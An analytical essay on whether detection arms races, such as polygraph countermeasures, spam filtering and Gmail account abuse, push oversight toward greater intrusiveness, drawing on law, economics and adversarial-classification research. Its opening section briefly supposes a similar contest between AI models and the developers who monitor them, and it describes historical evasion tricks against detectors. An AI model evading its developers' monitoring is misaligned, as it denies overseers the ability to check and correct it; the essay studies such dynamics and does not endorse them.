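# Do detection arms races ratchet toward ever more intrusive oversight?

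## What is a detection arms race, and what would make it a ratchet?

A detection arms race is a contest in which people learn to beat a test and the testers change it in response. The sociologist Gary Marx (2009), in *A Tack in the Shoe and Taking Off the Shoe*, gives the example of the polygraph, or lie detector, which records bodily reactions such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. Some subjects hid a tack in a shoe and stepped on it to distort the readings, so examiners had subjects take their shoes off. Other subjects clenched their sphincter muscles, and examiners put sensor pads on the chair and under the feet. By 2009 the main handbook on beating the test recommended biting the tongue, which the pads presumably cannot pick up. The US Defense Department was by then offering examiners a 40-hour course on such tricks.

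Similar contests run between spammers and email filters, athletes and doping laboratories, cheats and game companies, and suspects and police. One may be starting between AI models and the developers who monitor them. Each has a detector, which is any person, test or program that tries to tell rule-breaking from permitted behaviour, and an evader, which is whoever changes behaviour so that the detector misses the rule-breaking. An escalation is a step that makes detection more intrusive. An arms race is a ratchet, named after the toothed wheel that turns only one way, if evasion drives a series of escalations and hardly any are later undone.

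Detectors also produce false positives, which are innocent cases that they flag. When rule-breakers are rare, false positives can far outnumber the rule-breakers caught. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of an imaginary agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A polygraph test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees, or about 200 for every spy caught. Examiners could adjust the threshold until only 39 loyal employees failed, but then eight of the ten spies would pass. At the report's launch, the committee's chair, Stephen Fienberg (2002), pointed out that these figures assume no spy uses countermeasures. If some do, the agency catches fewer spies and still has just as many false positives.

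Doctors face the same problem with imperfect screening tests. The council notes that they sometimes resolve it with a more accurate second test, which is generally more invasive or more expensive. The polygraph has no such second test, but the comparison shows that a wish to clear the innocent can also lead to deeper examination, even when no one is trying to evade detection.

### Five measures of intrusiveness

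Taking off a shoe costs a subject very little, and handing over five years of location records costs a good deal more. To say that detection has become more intrusive, one needs a way to compare the two. Intrusiveness here means how much a detector takes from those it watches, and it has five measures:

- Depth is how far inside the person or machine the detector reaches. An X-ray for swallowed packets of drugs goes deeper than a search of pockets.
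- Breadth is how many people the detector covers. American phone companies log the locations of some 400 million devices, whether or not the police suspect the owners of anything.
- Duration is how long someone gathers the data and how long someone keeps them. Those same phone companies tend to store location records for up to five years.
- Link to identity is how firmly the data attach to one person. A retinal scan ties an entry log to a body, whereas anyone can borrow a password.
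- Compulsion is how hard it is to refuse. Drunk drivers may have to fit a breath-test lock to the ignition after a conviction.

The phone figures come from *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 case in which the US Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to obtain seven days or more of a customer's location records. In *The Many Revolutions of Carpenter*, Paul Ohm (2019) identifies the factors the court relied on, which resemble all of the five measures except link to identity. (Ohm uses "breadth" for time and "comprehensive reach" for the number of people.) The case also shows why a single measure would mislead. Each record placed the defendant's phone only within a wedge of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, so on its own it had very little depth. But the government had 127 days of such records, about 101 a day, from which it could work out a detailed log of the defendant's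 movements.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. In 2006–2007 the US Department of Energy cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. This greatly reduced the breadth of screening but not the depth of the examination for the employees who still had to take it.

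### Four ways to answer an evader

Marx groups the counter-moves available to a detector's operator into four types: improving the technology; creating uncertainty through randomness, repetition and deception; using multiple means; and introducing new rules and penalties. Only some of these require more data.

Better detection technology often collects more information about the people being monitored. The polygraph's sensor pads, for example, record muscle movements that examiners had previously ignored. The addition can be small. A drug-testing laboratory that takes the temperature of a urine sample, to catch people who bring in someone else's, adds only one measurement to a sample it already has. Sellers of substitute urine responded with heat strips. Other improvements collect nothing new. Some shops switched to anti-theft tags that work by sound waves because thieves had been carrying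 goods out in metal-lined bags that blocked the older tags, but the new tags give the shop the same information. A laser speed gun likewise measures a car's speed, as radar does, but too quickly for the driver to brake.

Uncertainty can even reduce the amount of watching. A customs service that picks travellers from a table of random numbers searches fewer people than one that searches everybody, and smugglers cannot plan around it. Marx quotes a customs official as saying, "If you have a predictable regimen, it can be exploited." But random searches include some people who have given no cause for suspicion. Repetition does add data, as when an ignition lock requires further breath tests during the journey. Deception can increase compulsion without adding data. A camera hidden in a smoke detector may record no more than a visible one would, but people cannot refuse or avoid a camera they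 do not know about.

Checking identity in several ways almost always requires more from the person being checked. An office that used to ask for a password may now also ask for a document, a fingerprint and a face scan, so that someone who has stolen one of them still fails on the others. Marx himself uses the word "ratcheting" for identity checks that pile up after someone discovers a fraud.

New rules and penalties don't seem to require more data. American states have banned products for falsifying drug tests, and some places confiscate radar detectors. But enforcing such rules may require more data, and police have acquired a device that detects radar detectors. A rule can also secure access to data for later, as a 1994 US law did when it required telephone companies to install equipment that police could readily wiretap. Other rules can reduce the need for data, since there is much less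 to check when everyone qualifies for a benefit. In *Opposing surveillance*, Brian Martin (2007) suggests offering free or cheap food to anyone who wants it, instead of keeping extensive records on poor people to stop them cheating on welfare.

So an operator can respond to evasion without becoming more intrusive, by randomising, penalising, redesigning the rule or giving up. The question for any real arms race is how often the operator chose to collect more information instead.

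### Three claims inside the ratchet thesis

Those who speak of a ratchet are usually making three claims at once:

1. Evasion causes the escalation.
2. Escalations are rarely reversed.
3. No stable stopping point exists.

A history can bear out one of these and sink another, so each needs its own test.

Escalations that came before any evasion, or that followed from cheaper equipment, a scandal or a commercial opportunity, would count against the first claim. So would cases where evasion grew and the operator did not change the detector. The polygraph's sensor pads support the claim, since examiners introduced them to counter a known trick. Phone location records do not support it, because phone companies compiled them for their own business purposes before the police asked for them. The order of events is better evidence than the reasons agencies give, because, as Martin observes, proponents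 of surveillance typically justify it by appealing to widely shared values, and catching cheats is one of the easiest justifications to defend.

Testing the second claim means looking for intrusive measures that were withdrawn and stayed withdrawn while evaders were still active. The Energy Department's cut in polygraph screening looks like one. Marx mentions two schemes that collapsed when enough people objected: the Clipper chip, a US government encryption standard that would have let officials decrypt communications, and Lotus Marketplace, a marketing database of American households. But neither had become established, so they are better evidence that the public can block a measure early than that anyone removes one later.

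Legal limits are harder to classify. Marx (2015), in *Surveillance Studies*, describes tools that spread by "creep or gallop" and then undergo "constriction" as laws catch up. One of his examples is the 2008 US act against genetic discrimination. Marx also warns that regulation can backfire, because officials who hesitated to use a doubtful tactic may use it more freely once a law sets out how. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search even when they obtain only about two hours of a person's phone location data. The ruling limits police access to the data but does not reverse its collection. By then Google, which had supplied the data, had stopped keeping location histories on its servers and left them on users' devices, so a similar demand to Google would now produce nothing. Google's change is a full reversal, but only for one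 company, since many other apps still collect such data (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026).

Martin takes the gloomier view that privacy agencies in most countries "have been ceding ground for decades" and that governments can easily roll back reforms. Martin makes these claims in an essay on campaign tactics and does not count the measures adopted and dropped. Such a count would be difficult because a measure that lapses quietly leaves less of a trace than one that stays.

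The third claim would fail if there were long periods in which evaders kept trying, the detector still worked tolerably well, and intrusiveness stayed level. Marx describes surveillance and evasion as a "moving equilibrium", meaning that neither side keeps an advantage for long. Intrusiveness can rise even while the two sides stay balanced in this way. The polygraph examiner and the determined liar might be as evenly matched after the sensor pads as they were before the tack, but the subject would still have given up more. An even contest is therefore no evidence that intrusiveness has stopped rising, and the five measures are needed to check that directly.

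### What drives the steps on, and what holds them back

The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, made a clear case for a ratchet six months after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). In *The Flawed Logic of Secret Mass Surveillance*, Jay Stanley (2013) starts from the premise that a watcher learns most from people who do not expect to be watched. The watcher can catch them off guard by using a known technique so rarely that nobody expects it, as telephone taps under warrant have always done, or by using a technique that nobody knows about. Mass surveillance is by definition not rare, and it cannot stay secret for long. Stanley cites a 1970 Defense Department report that gave one year as the most reasonable assumption about how long a technological secret would keep.

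People will therefore find out, and those with the most to hide will move to some less convenient channel, even if that means meeting in the middle of a field. Agencies will then most want to watch those channels, so at each turn of the race an agency ends up, in Stanley's words, "extending its spying into new vectors of our lives." Most people, meanwhile, keep sending messages through the channels that the old system watches. This matters for the second claim as well as the third, because it gives the agency no reason to remove the old system when it adds a new layer to follow the evaders.

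Stanley reasons from incentives and does not survey past cases, so the argument is a prediction. Stanley also argues that surveillance can avoid this escalation if it is targeted, uses publicly known techniques and follows public rules. The thesis is therefore narrower than the third claim, because only mass surveillance is said to have no stopping point. Agencies can limit themselves to targeted surveillance only if they can identify their targets beforehand. Patrick Kelley, then the FBI's acting general counsel, told Congress that this was not possible in terrorism prevention because "we don't know who we're after".

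Marx is more sceptical of dark forecasts and cautions that a possible bad outcome is not inevitable. The article lists forces that keep surveillance below its technical limit. Surveillance takes money and staff, and it conflicts with other values. Human behaviour is ambiguous and depends on context, so data need interpretation. Complex, interconnected systems are hard to control, and the watchers can be compromised, as when a supervisor warns a worker that a drug test is coming. People under surveillance also resist, individually or in organised movements.

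Cost probably limits surveillance less than it used to. Ohm reports a calculation by Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani, who used FBI manuals and salary tables to compare the costs of different ways to follow a suspect. Covert pursuit cost 28 times as much as a GPS tracker, and phone tracking cost just over half as much as GPS. But following up on the information collected can still be expensive. The imaginary agency has to investigate all 1,606 people who failed the polygraph to find eight spies, and the cost of those investigations grows with the number of people it screens.

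Resistance can drive the growth of surveillance or slow it. But Marx thinks that most people accept surveillance, gladly or out of resignation, and that many have no practical means of avoiding it. Resistance therefore does little to slow the growth in many settings. This also weakens the first claim, because evasion cannot explain much of the growth where hardly anyone evades.

The effect of competing values is easiest to see in the courts. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Orin Kerr (2011) argues that American judges have for generations restored the balance between police and suspects. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Kerr finds that the Supreme Court tends to tighten this protection when a new technology makes evidence much easier for the government to get, and to loosen it when a new technology makes evidence much harder to get. In a later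 book, quoted in Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr calls this "now the Supreme Court's adopted methodology" and cites *Carpenter* as part of the proof.

If Kerr is right, courts effectively restrain state surveillance, at least in one country. But they also loosen the rules when a new technology helps criminals. Criminals gained from the car, and police may now search one without the warrant they would need for a house. The judges hold the government's power to obtain evidence steady, and against inventive evaders that can require steadily more intrusive methods. Kerr also wants the court to wait until a technology and its uses have settled before ruling on it, since early rulings are likely to be wrong. In the meantime, the police can keep using the new tool under the old rules.

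## Why would evasion lead a detector to collect more data?

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office could in theory pick promising pupils by counting the books in their homes. But books are cheap, and parents who heard about the rule could buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce the general problem that evaders learn to fake the signal a detector relies on. The operator then looks for a signal that is harder to fake, which might be a supervised exam in the case of the admissions office.

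The signal that is harder to fake may already be in the operator's data. Detection becomes more intrusive only if the operator has to start collecting it. Computer scientists have modelled the contest between detector and evader as a game, and their results give some idea of how well an operator can detect evaders without collecting new data.

### Doing more with the same data

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues studied spam filters that used naive Bayes, a simple statistical method. Such a filter scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if the sum of its words' scores is too high. Spammers had learned to lower this sum by padding their messages with words common in legitimate mail.

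The researchers treated this as a game in which each side weighs losses against gains. Every change to a message counts as a loss for the spammer, and no spammer will edit a message so heavily that it stops selling the product. The filter's operator gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes and from measuring each feature of a message. The operator calculates how likely it is that an innocent-looking message is spam, disguised in the way that loses the spammer the least. If that is likely enough, the filter blocks the message.

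The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. Once a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481. The adapted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail, and it still used only the words in each message.

The assumptions favoured the filter. Each side knew the other's costs, the operator had a clean set of old messages to train the filter on, and the spammer did not realise that the filter had adapted. When the two sides responded to each other over many rounds, their strategies never settled. The spammer added whichever words looked most innocent, the filter began to count those words as signs of spam, and the spammer dropped them, so they began to look innocent again. The filter's performance swung between two levels.

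So this contest cycled without escalating, but it could hardly have done otherwise, because the researchers had fixed the list of features in advance. Modeling a ratchet would require letting people add new features in each round, which the researchers left for future work. They proved that the game has a stable solution, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, but only in the special case where each disguise either subtracts one unit from the evader's payoff or is impossible.

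Keeping the rule secret may not prevent evasion. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly, and asked how much they would have to find out. They gave efficient methods for learning enough to beat any filter that adds up weighted scores, as naive Bayes does, and showed that the methods worked on real spam data. Hardt and colleagues also doubt that secrecy is a robust defence, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions.

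### Signals that cost more to fake

Hardt and colleagues therefore assume that the operator publishes the rule, and that each person sees it and changes whatever is worth changing to pass. Suppose a school place is worth just over $200 to every family and a book costs $10. Every family will then buy up to 20 books to get in. A school that wants the children from homes with at least 100 books can admit exactly those families by requiring 120. The school needs no new data, but a family that already owned 100 books must now buy 20 more.

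They proved that a rule of this form is the best possible whenever each position takes a fixed amount of effort to reach and moving up takes the difference. They also gave an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule from examples. When the effort of moving can follow any pattern, they showed that even getting very close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always find even a rule that small changes would not improve. An operator facing complicated evaders therefore can't count on calculating the best use of existing data, and may have to proceed by trial and error.

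Hardt and colleagues also tried their approach on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site, half of them spam. They guessed how much it would hurt a spammer to change each feature. Padding a review with extra words does a spammer almost no harm, but a review without its link or phone number no longer brings in customers. A rule built on these guesses beat a standard classifier even with only a little simulated gaming, and even when the guesses were partly wrong.

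A link in a review is hard to change, and a detector can use it without collecting anything more from the reviewer. The detector needs other data when all the data it already has is easy to change. If books were free, the number a family owned would not distinguish it from other families, and the school would have to look at something else. Neither model covers this step, so the rest of the argument is an inference. Signals tend to be hard to fake because they depend on a person's body, a long past or a verified identity. An email sender's reputation, for example, takes longer to build than an innocent sentence takes to write. Those qualities also make a signal intrusive, because they increase depth, duration and link to identity. A small deposit that the operator returns to those who follow the rules is an exception, because it would be costly to cheats and reveal very little about anyone.

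### How often must an operator check?

In the models so far, an operator who finds that a signal is easy to fake can only give it less weight or drop it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds the option of checking the signal. In its example, a loan applicant who falls just short of qualifying can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate assets at a cost of 0.2, plus a penalty of 2 if caught. If the lender detects 5% of false statements, the expected cost of lying is 0.3, so the applicant lies. If the lender detects 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential instead. The lender can then keep using a signal that would otherwise be worthless.

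Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the theory of such checks to studies of arms control in the 1960s. The simplest case is ticket inspection, which Avenhaus (2004) describes in *Applications of Inspection Games*, using Munich's public transport as an example. A fare-dodger saves the fare but risks a fine, so dodging stops paying when the chance of inspection times the fine equals the fare. If the fare were €3 and the fine €60, inspectors would have to check one passenger in twenty to remove the gain from dodging.

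In theory, the fines should then just cover the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus found that Munich's figures came close to meeting the condition for the inspection rate, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason, Avenhaus suggests, is that habitual dodgers recognise the inspectors before the inspectors reach them. Inspections therefore detect less evasion than their timetable would suggest.

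The condition therefore needs one more term. Let g be the gain from cheating, P the penalty, p the probability of an inspection and d the detection rate, meaning the chance that an inspection catches a cheat. A cheat expects to lose p × d × P, so cheating does not pay when

p × d × P ≥ g.

Suppose that the gain is 10 and the penalty is 100. The share of people whom the operator must inspect then depends on how well the evaders have learned to beat the test:

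| Detection rate (d) | Inspection probability needed (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.08 | 1.25, which is impossible |

As the detection rate falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the operator has to inspect half of the people instead of an eighth. The test itself has not changed, but its breadth has quadrupled. Once the rate has fallen to 0.08, inspecting everybody is not enough. (The formula assumes that a cheat who gets caught keeps the gain, as a fare-dodger keeps the ride. In Avenhaus's model of arms control the cheat loses the gain as well, which makes deterrence a little easier, but at a detection rate of 0.08 the operator would still need a probability of 1.14.)

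Evaders can lower the detection rate in ways that have nothing to do with the test. Heyes (1994) describes American environmental inspectors who, because of the constitutional right to privacy, had to make at least their initial checks from outside a firm's fence, using remote sensors. If the sensors became less accurate with distance, a firm could protect itself by buying more land. Inspectors could restore the detection rate by entering the site, so this evasion would give them a reason to inspect more intrusively, although the law prevented them from doing so for at least the initial checks.

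False positives also weaken deterrence, as Avenhaus points out, because people have less to gain from honesty if they may be penalized anyway. Suppose that the test with a detection rate of 0.2 also flags 5% of the honest people it examines, and that those flagged receive the full penalty. The operator then has to inspect two-thirds of the population instead of half.

An operator who has reached the bottom row of the table can raise the detection rate, raise the penalty or lower the gain from cheating. Raising the penalty or lowering the gain makes cheating less worthwhile without changing the test, but raising the detection rate requires a better test, which will often be more intrusive. Whether evasion leads to more intrusive detection therefore depends a good deal on how far the operator can raise the penalty or lower the gain instead.

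### Why not punish harder?

In theory, the cheapest response to evasion is a heavier penalty. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats offenders as people who weigh the expected gains from a crime against the expected losses. Police and courts are expensive, but a larger fine costs society almost nothing. If offenders cared only about the average penalty, a government could catch very few of them, punish those few very severely and get the same deterrence for less money. The operator with a detection rate of 0.08 could raise the penalty from 100 to 1,000 and go back to inspecting one person in eight.

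Becker himself notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when penalties are very high. Statutes also cap penalties, and offenders can't pay more than they own. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* lists other reasons economists have given for moderate fines, including the cost of collecting them and the principle that a punishment should reflect the seriousness of the offence. A penalty also works only on someone the operator can find. An anonymous spammer has no reason to fear a fine of any size, so heavier penalties may themselves require the operator to tie users more firmly to their identities.

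Severe punishment may also deter less than certain punishment. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe this, and that two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States usually found that the probability of conviction had the larger effect. Technion Canada's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence*, a summary of a later study, similarly argues for frequent, mild punishment. Where enforcement reached fewer than 10% of violations, an increase of a few percentage points drastically reduced violations. If this holds generally, an operator who wants to deter cheats has good reason to spend on monitoring before punishment.

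Evasion limits how well penalties deter crime. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that the highest possible fine is not necessarily best when offenders can spend resources to reduce their chance of getting caught. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, showed that heavier punishment or more enforcement can even increase crime.

A higher penalty can increase crime by making evasion worthwhile. Suppose an operator inspects half of all cases, detects 20% of the offences in the cases it inspects, and imposes a penalty of 100 for each offence it detects. The expected penalty per offence is then 10, so someone who could commit one offence worth 30 and another worth 6 commits only the first. For a single payment of 12, the offender could also buy a device that cuts the detection rate to 5%, but it is not quite worth the price. If the operator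 doubles the penalty to 200, the device becomes worth buying. It lowers the expected penalty per offence from 20 to 5, so the offender commits both offences, despite ending up worse off than before the penalty rose.

Lawmakers can respond by restricting the tools used for evasion. In *Controlling Avoidance*, Tabbach and Nussim compare taxing or otherwise regulating evasion in advance with punishing it afterwards, and find that regulation in advance, where feasible, reduces the incentive to evade. Bans on products for falsifying drug tests, for example, make it harder to fake a result without requiring anything more of the people who take the test.

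The choice also depends on who suffers from mistakes. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that does not suffer when it accuses honest people will prefer severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts the harm to the innocent will prefer milder penalties and more checks. More monitoring is therefore sometimes more humane, at least if the checks themselves do little harm. In their model, though, the best amount of checking is the least that deters cheating, because any more only adds false accusations. The operator therefore has a point at which to stop adding checks, but that point rises whenever evaders get better at avoiding detection.

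### Why not make cheating less worthwhile?

The gain from cheating depends partly on what the honest alternative costs. In the loan example, the lender has to detect 20% of false statements about assets to make honesty the better choice. If the credential cost 0.4 instead of 0.6, detecting 10% would be enough. Subsidising the course could replace half of the checking without requiring more documents from anyone.

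But the gain is often what the operator wants to offer. A sports federation could reduce doping by abolishing prizes, and a lender could reduce fraud by refusing to lend, but neither would have much left to protect. Giving less weight to a signal that people can fake also hurts honest applicants, who benefit less from reporting their real assets. In other cases the operator has no control over the gain, as when spammers profit from the goods they advertise through an email provider.

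### More data without any evasion

An operator may want more data to confirm a detector's results even when nobody is evading it. Suppose an online game has 1,000,000 players and 1% of them cheat. The company's test catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest players. It flags 9,000 cheats and 9,900 honest players, so if the company banned everyone flagged, more than half of the bans would be mistakes.

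The company then gives everyone it has flagged another test, which catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest players. This leaves 7,200 cheats and 495 honest players flagged. About 6% of the bans would now be mistakes, but another 1,800 cheats would go free.

This works so well only because the two tests are independent, meaning that an honest player who fails one is no more likely than any other honest player to fail the other. If both tests measured shooting accuracy, for example, an exceptionally skilled player would probably fail both. Independent tests generally need different information, so the company might examine the software on the player's computer as well as the play. It would do this to protect honest players. The extra test also has much less breadth, covering 18,900 people instead of a million.

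Demanding stronger evidence from the original test would avoid collecting new data but, as with the polygraph, would miss more cheats. Dalvi and colleagues regard false positives as the most serious error in spam filtering, because losing a legitimate message can be disastrous while one more piece of spam is a small nuisance. When they raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate message from 10 to 1,000, the ordinary filter missed 165 of the 481 undisguised spam messages, up from 94. To reduce both kinds of mistake, an operator usually needs better information.

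### What else could explain the growth?

In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the operator measures a feature only if doing so improves the expected result by more than the measurement costs. When spammers learn to fake the features that cost little to measure, those features become less informative, and features that were too expensive before may become worth measuring. But anything else that raises the benefit of a measurement or reduces its cost will have the same effect, so a historian who attributes an increase in data collection to evasion has to rule out these other causes.

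Apart from evasion, the most common reason to collect more data is probably that collection has become cheaper. Becker argues that technologies such as fingerprinting, wiretapping, computers and lie detection reduce the need for severe punishment by making it cheaper to convict offenders. He suggests that this may be why punishments grew milder as police technology improved. If so, governments could have moved from punishing to watching even if offenders had not become better at evasion. One sign of this cause would be operators with hardly any evaders adopting the same technology once its price fell.

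Some data, such as the phone companies' location records, also have commercial value, so collecting them may bring in more than it costs. The operator will then probably gather more data than the detector uses, or keep the data long after the detector has stopped using them.

After an attack or a scandal, a missed case looks much more serious than it did the week before, and a measure that had seemed excessive may suddenly seem worthwhile, even if the detection rate hasn't changed. But a crisis can also expose someone who had successfully evaded detection, so historians have to ask whether the new measure would have caught that person or whether officials had wanted it for years and used the crisis to introduce it.

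If the operator instead added the new test to reduce false positives, the test would likely follow complaints from innocent people, and the operator would use it mainly on those whom an earlier test had flagged. If the operator uses it on everyone from the start, this explanation is less likely.

The operator may ignore the burden on the people it observes. Dalvi and colleagues mention counter-terrorism, where measuring features can require many staff and expensive equipment, raise privacy issues and burden millions of people. An agency pays for the staff and equipment, but most of the loss of privacy falls on others. Each of these causes is therefore stronger than it would be if the operator bore the full burden itself.

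Evasion and falling prices can also work together. Evasion may make a deeper signal worth having years before it is cheap enough to collect. The operator would then adopt it when the price fell, and the date alone would suggest that evasion played no part. Comparing operators is more helpful in such a case. If those who faced the same prices but few evaders did not adopt the signal, evasion probably mattered.

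## Did the fight against spam lead email providers to watch more?

Spam made up about 10% of all email in 1998 and as much as 80% by 2007, according to Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007), who drew partly on work at Microsoft's webmail service, Hotmail. *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (Hearn, 2014) is the most detailed account of how a large provider fought it. Mike Hearn worked on Gmail's anti-abuse team for about four and a half years and wrote the account eight months after leaving Google. It is one engineer's recollection, and Hearn is open about his belief that privacy and abuse control may conflict, but it agrees on the main steps with what Google's spam team published at the time.

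### From words to senders

The earliest filters looked for telltale patterns of letters. Spammers got past them by randomising their text, and the filters also blocked legitimate mail. Gmail once discarded messages meant for an Italian woman called Olivia Gradina, because the end of her first name and the start of her surname spell "viagra".

Email operators next shared lists of the internet (IP) addresses that sent spam. Unlike a new spelling, a new address costs a spammer money. Spammers responded with botnets, networks of virus-infected computers, mostly in people's homes. Goodman and colleagues mention one botnet operator who charged $3 per computer per month. Spam fighters then identified the addresses that internet companies assign to homes, which should not be sending email directly, and refused mail from all of them. These steps collected no new information from people who write or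 read email, since a mail server always receives the address of the machine that contacts it.

Filters that learn from examples needed more data. Microsoft trained its first one on mail that 20 users had labelled by hand, and went months without retraining it. Once spammers worked out which words to avoid, Microsoft had to gather more mail and retrain more often. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or good.

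Such filters need legitimate mail as well as spam, and few people want strangers to study theirs. In *Spam*, a history of the subject, Brunton describes how some computer scientists began turning emails from the energy company Enron into test material. A US regulator investigating the company had published 619,446 messages from the accounts of 158 people, including messages about office politics and wedding contractors.

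### How a reputation score works

Gmail's own filter relied mainly on reputation. It gave each sending domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) a score from 0 to 100, where 70 meant that about 30% of the domain's mail was spam. The score was a moving average, so older mail gradually stopped affecting it. It combined the filter's classifications with those of users who clicked "Report spam" or "Not spam", and gave the users' classifications much more weight. A message that a user left unmarked counted as legitimate.

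Hearn says that such a system must be able to read all mail, good and bad, because otherwise it cannot correct its mistakes. A simplified example shows part of the reason. If a shop sends 1,000,000 messages, a spammer sends 1,250, and each draws 1,000 complaints, the two look the same on complaints alone. Scored by the percentage of messages that drew no complaint, the shop gets 99.9 and the spammer gets 20.

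But that calculation only requires the provider to count everyone's mail, so it justifies only broader monitoring. Links created the need for deeper monitoring. As with the spam reviews that Hardt and colleagues studied, a spammer cannot drop the link without losing customers, so Gmail began to score the domains in links as well. Spammers tried breaking up the links and asking readers to reassemble them, but many readers couldn't or wouldn't, and profits fell. They bought random domains in bulk until registrars cracked down, then used free blogs and link-shortening services with good reputations. Google then connected its spam filter to its own hosting services, which automatically took down pages whose reputation fell. The filter now affected people who published web pages as well as people who sent mail.

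The scores also affected each other. If a known bad link arrived from an unknown address, the address got a bad reputation too. A spammer who changed everything except one detail could lose all the new links and addresses at once, so each added feature made the others harder to fake. This gave Google a reason to extract as many features as possible from each message. Google also had to score faster, because the first version took hours to update and spammers moved faster than that.

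Email providers did not need more data in every round. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised letters as numeric codes, which the recipient's screen turned back into letters. Legitimate senders hardly ever do this, so the codes were a sign of spam, and a year later spammers had dropped the trick. Goodman and colleagues tested old and new filters on old and new mail, and found no material difference in performance related to the age of the mail. They could not tell whether spam was getting harder to catch or spammers were rotating through their tricks. Dalvi and colleagues' model would predict the rotation.

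### Checking the sender instead of the message

A reputation is of little use if anyone can forge the sender's name. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Gmail used SPF and DKIM's forerunner to decide whose reputation a message should affect. DMARC, added later, lets the domain's owner tell other providers what to do with mail that fails the checks. None of these requires a provider to read any more of a message. They do tie mail more firmly to an identity, but that identity is an organisation's domain rather than a person.

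Large providers have since made these checks compulsory. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing mail, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed for Outlook.com in May 2025. Google began rejecting more non-compliant mail in November 2025. Recipients give up nothing under these rules, and the burden falls on senders, probably most heavily on small organisations that run their own mail systems without a specialist.

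But spammers can authenticate their mail too. When Microsoft's similar scheme, SenderID, came out in 2004, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and truthfully certified that their mail came from those domains. Authentication identifies the sender, but the filter still has to work out the sender's reputation. According to Word to the Wise, a blog by email delivery specialists, modern filters judge the whole message, including its address, authentication and links. Filters therefore still read content as well as checking authentication.

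### From messages to account holders

Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen report in *The War Against Spam* that authentication also led spammers to move to reputable free webmail services, whose mail passes SPF and DKIM automatically. Gmail was especially attractive because it left the user's IP address out of outgoing messages. This was good for privacy, but it also made Gmail, in Hearn's description, the world's biggest anonymous remailer. Google was soon testing outgoing and internal messages as well as incoming ones. Spammers also used free accounts to mark their own mail as "not spam".

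Between about 2006 and 2010, much of the team's work therefore went into filtering sign-ups. Hearn wrote a system that detected automated registration by sending each browser a small encrypted program, different every time. Anyone who tripped an abuse filter had to receive a code by text message or voice call, so people who had given no personal details now had to prove that they had a phone.

When this work began, a thousand Gmail accounts cost about $25 on the black market. The team raised the price to roughly $100, while a thousand Hotmail accounts cost $10. According to Hearn, it was hard to raise the Gmail price further because large websites use phone checks to let through people their filters have wrongly flagged. Once accounts cost enough, sellers can profitably buy SIM cards in bulk and pass the same check.

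Sellers also found ways to lower that ceiling. In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues describe buying phone-verified Google accounts from underground merchants for $85 to $500 per thousand. Some prices fell by 30–40% over several months because the merchants had discovered free internet phone numbers. Solving one puzzle produced a number that could claim five forwarding numbers from Google's own phone service. Each of those could verify five accounts, for a total of 25. Prices recovered after Google blocked these numbers and limited other internet numbers and some Indian and Indonesian carriers to one account per number.

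Google did this with data it already had, by assigning reputations to phone carriers. This also harmed innocent people. At the most abused carriers from those two countries, 91% to 99% of registrations came from good users, some of whom presumably shared a phone with their families.

Around 2010, some spammers switched from creating new accounts to stealing existing ones, because spam filters are more likely to let through mail from someone the recipient knows. *An update on our war against account hijackers* (Hearn, 2013) describes one attacker who tried stolen passwords on a million Google accounts a day for weeks. Google responded by assessing every sign-in by every user, which could mean every five minutes for a mail program checking for new messages. More than 120 variables could affect the decision, including whether the sign-in came from an unexpected country. By early 2013, the number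 of compromised accounts had fallen 99.7% from its 2011 peak.

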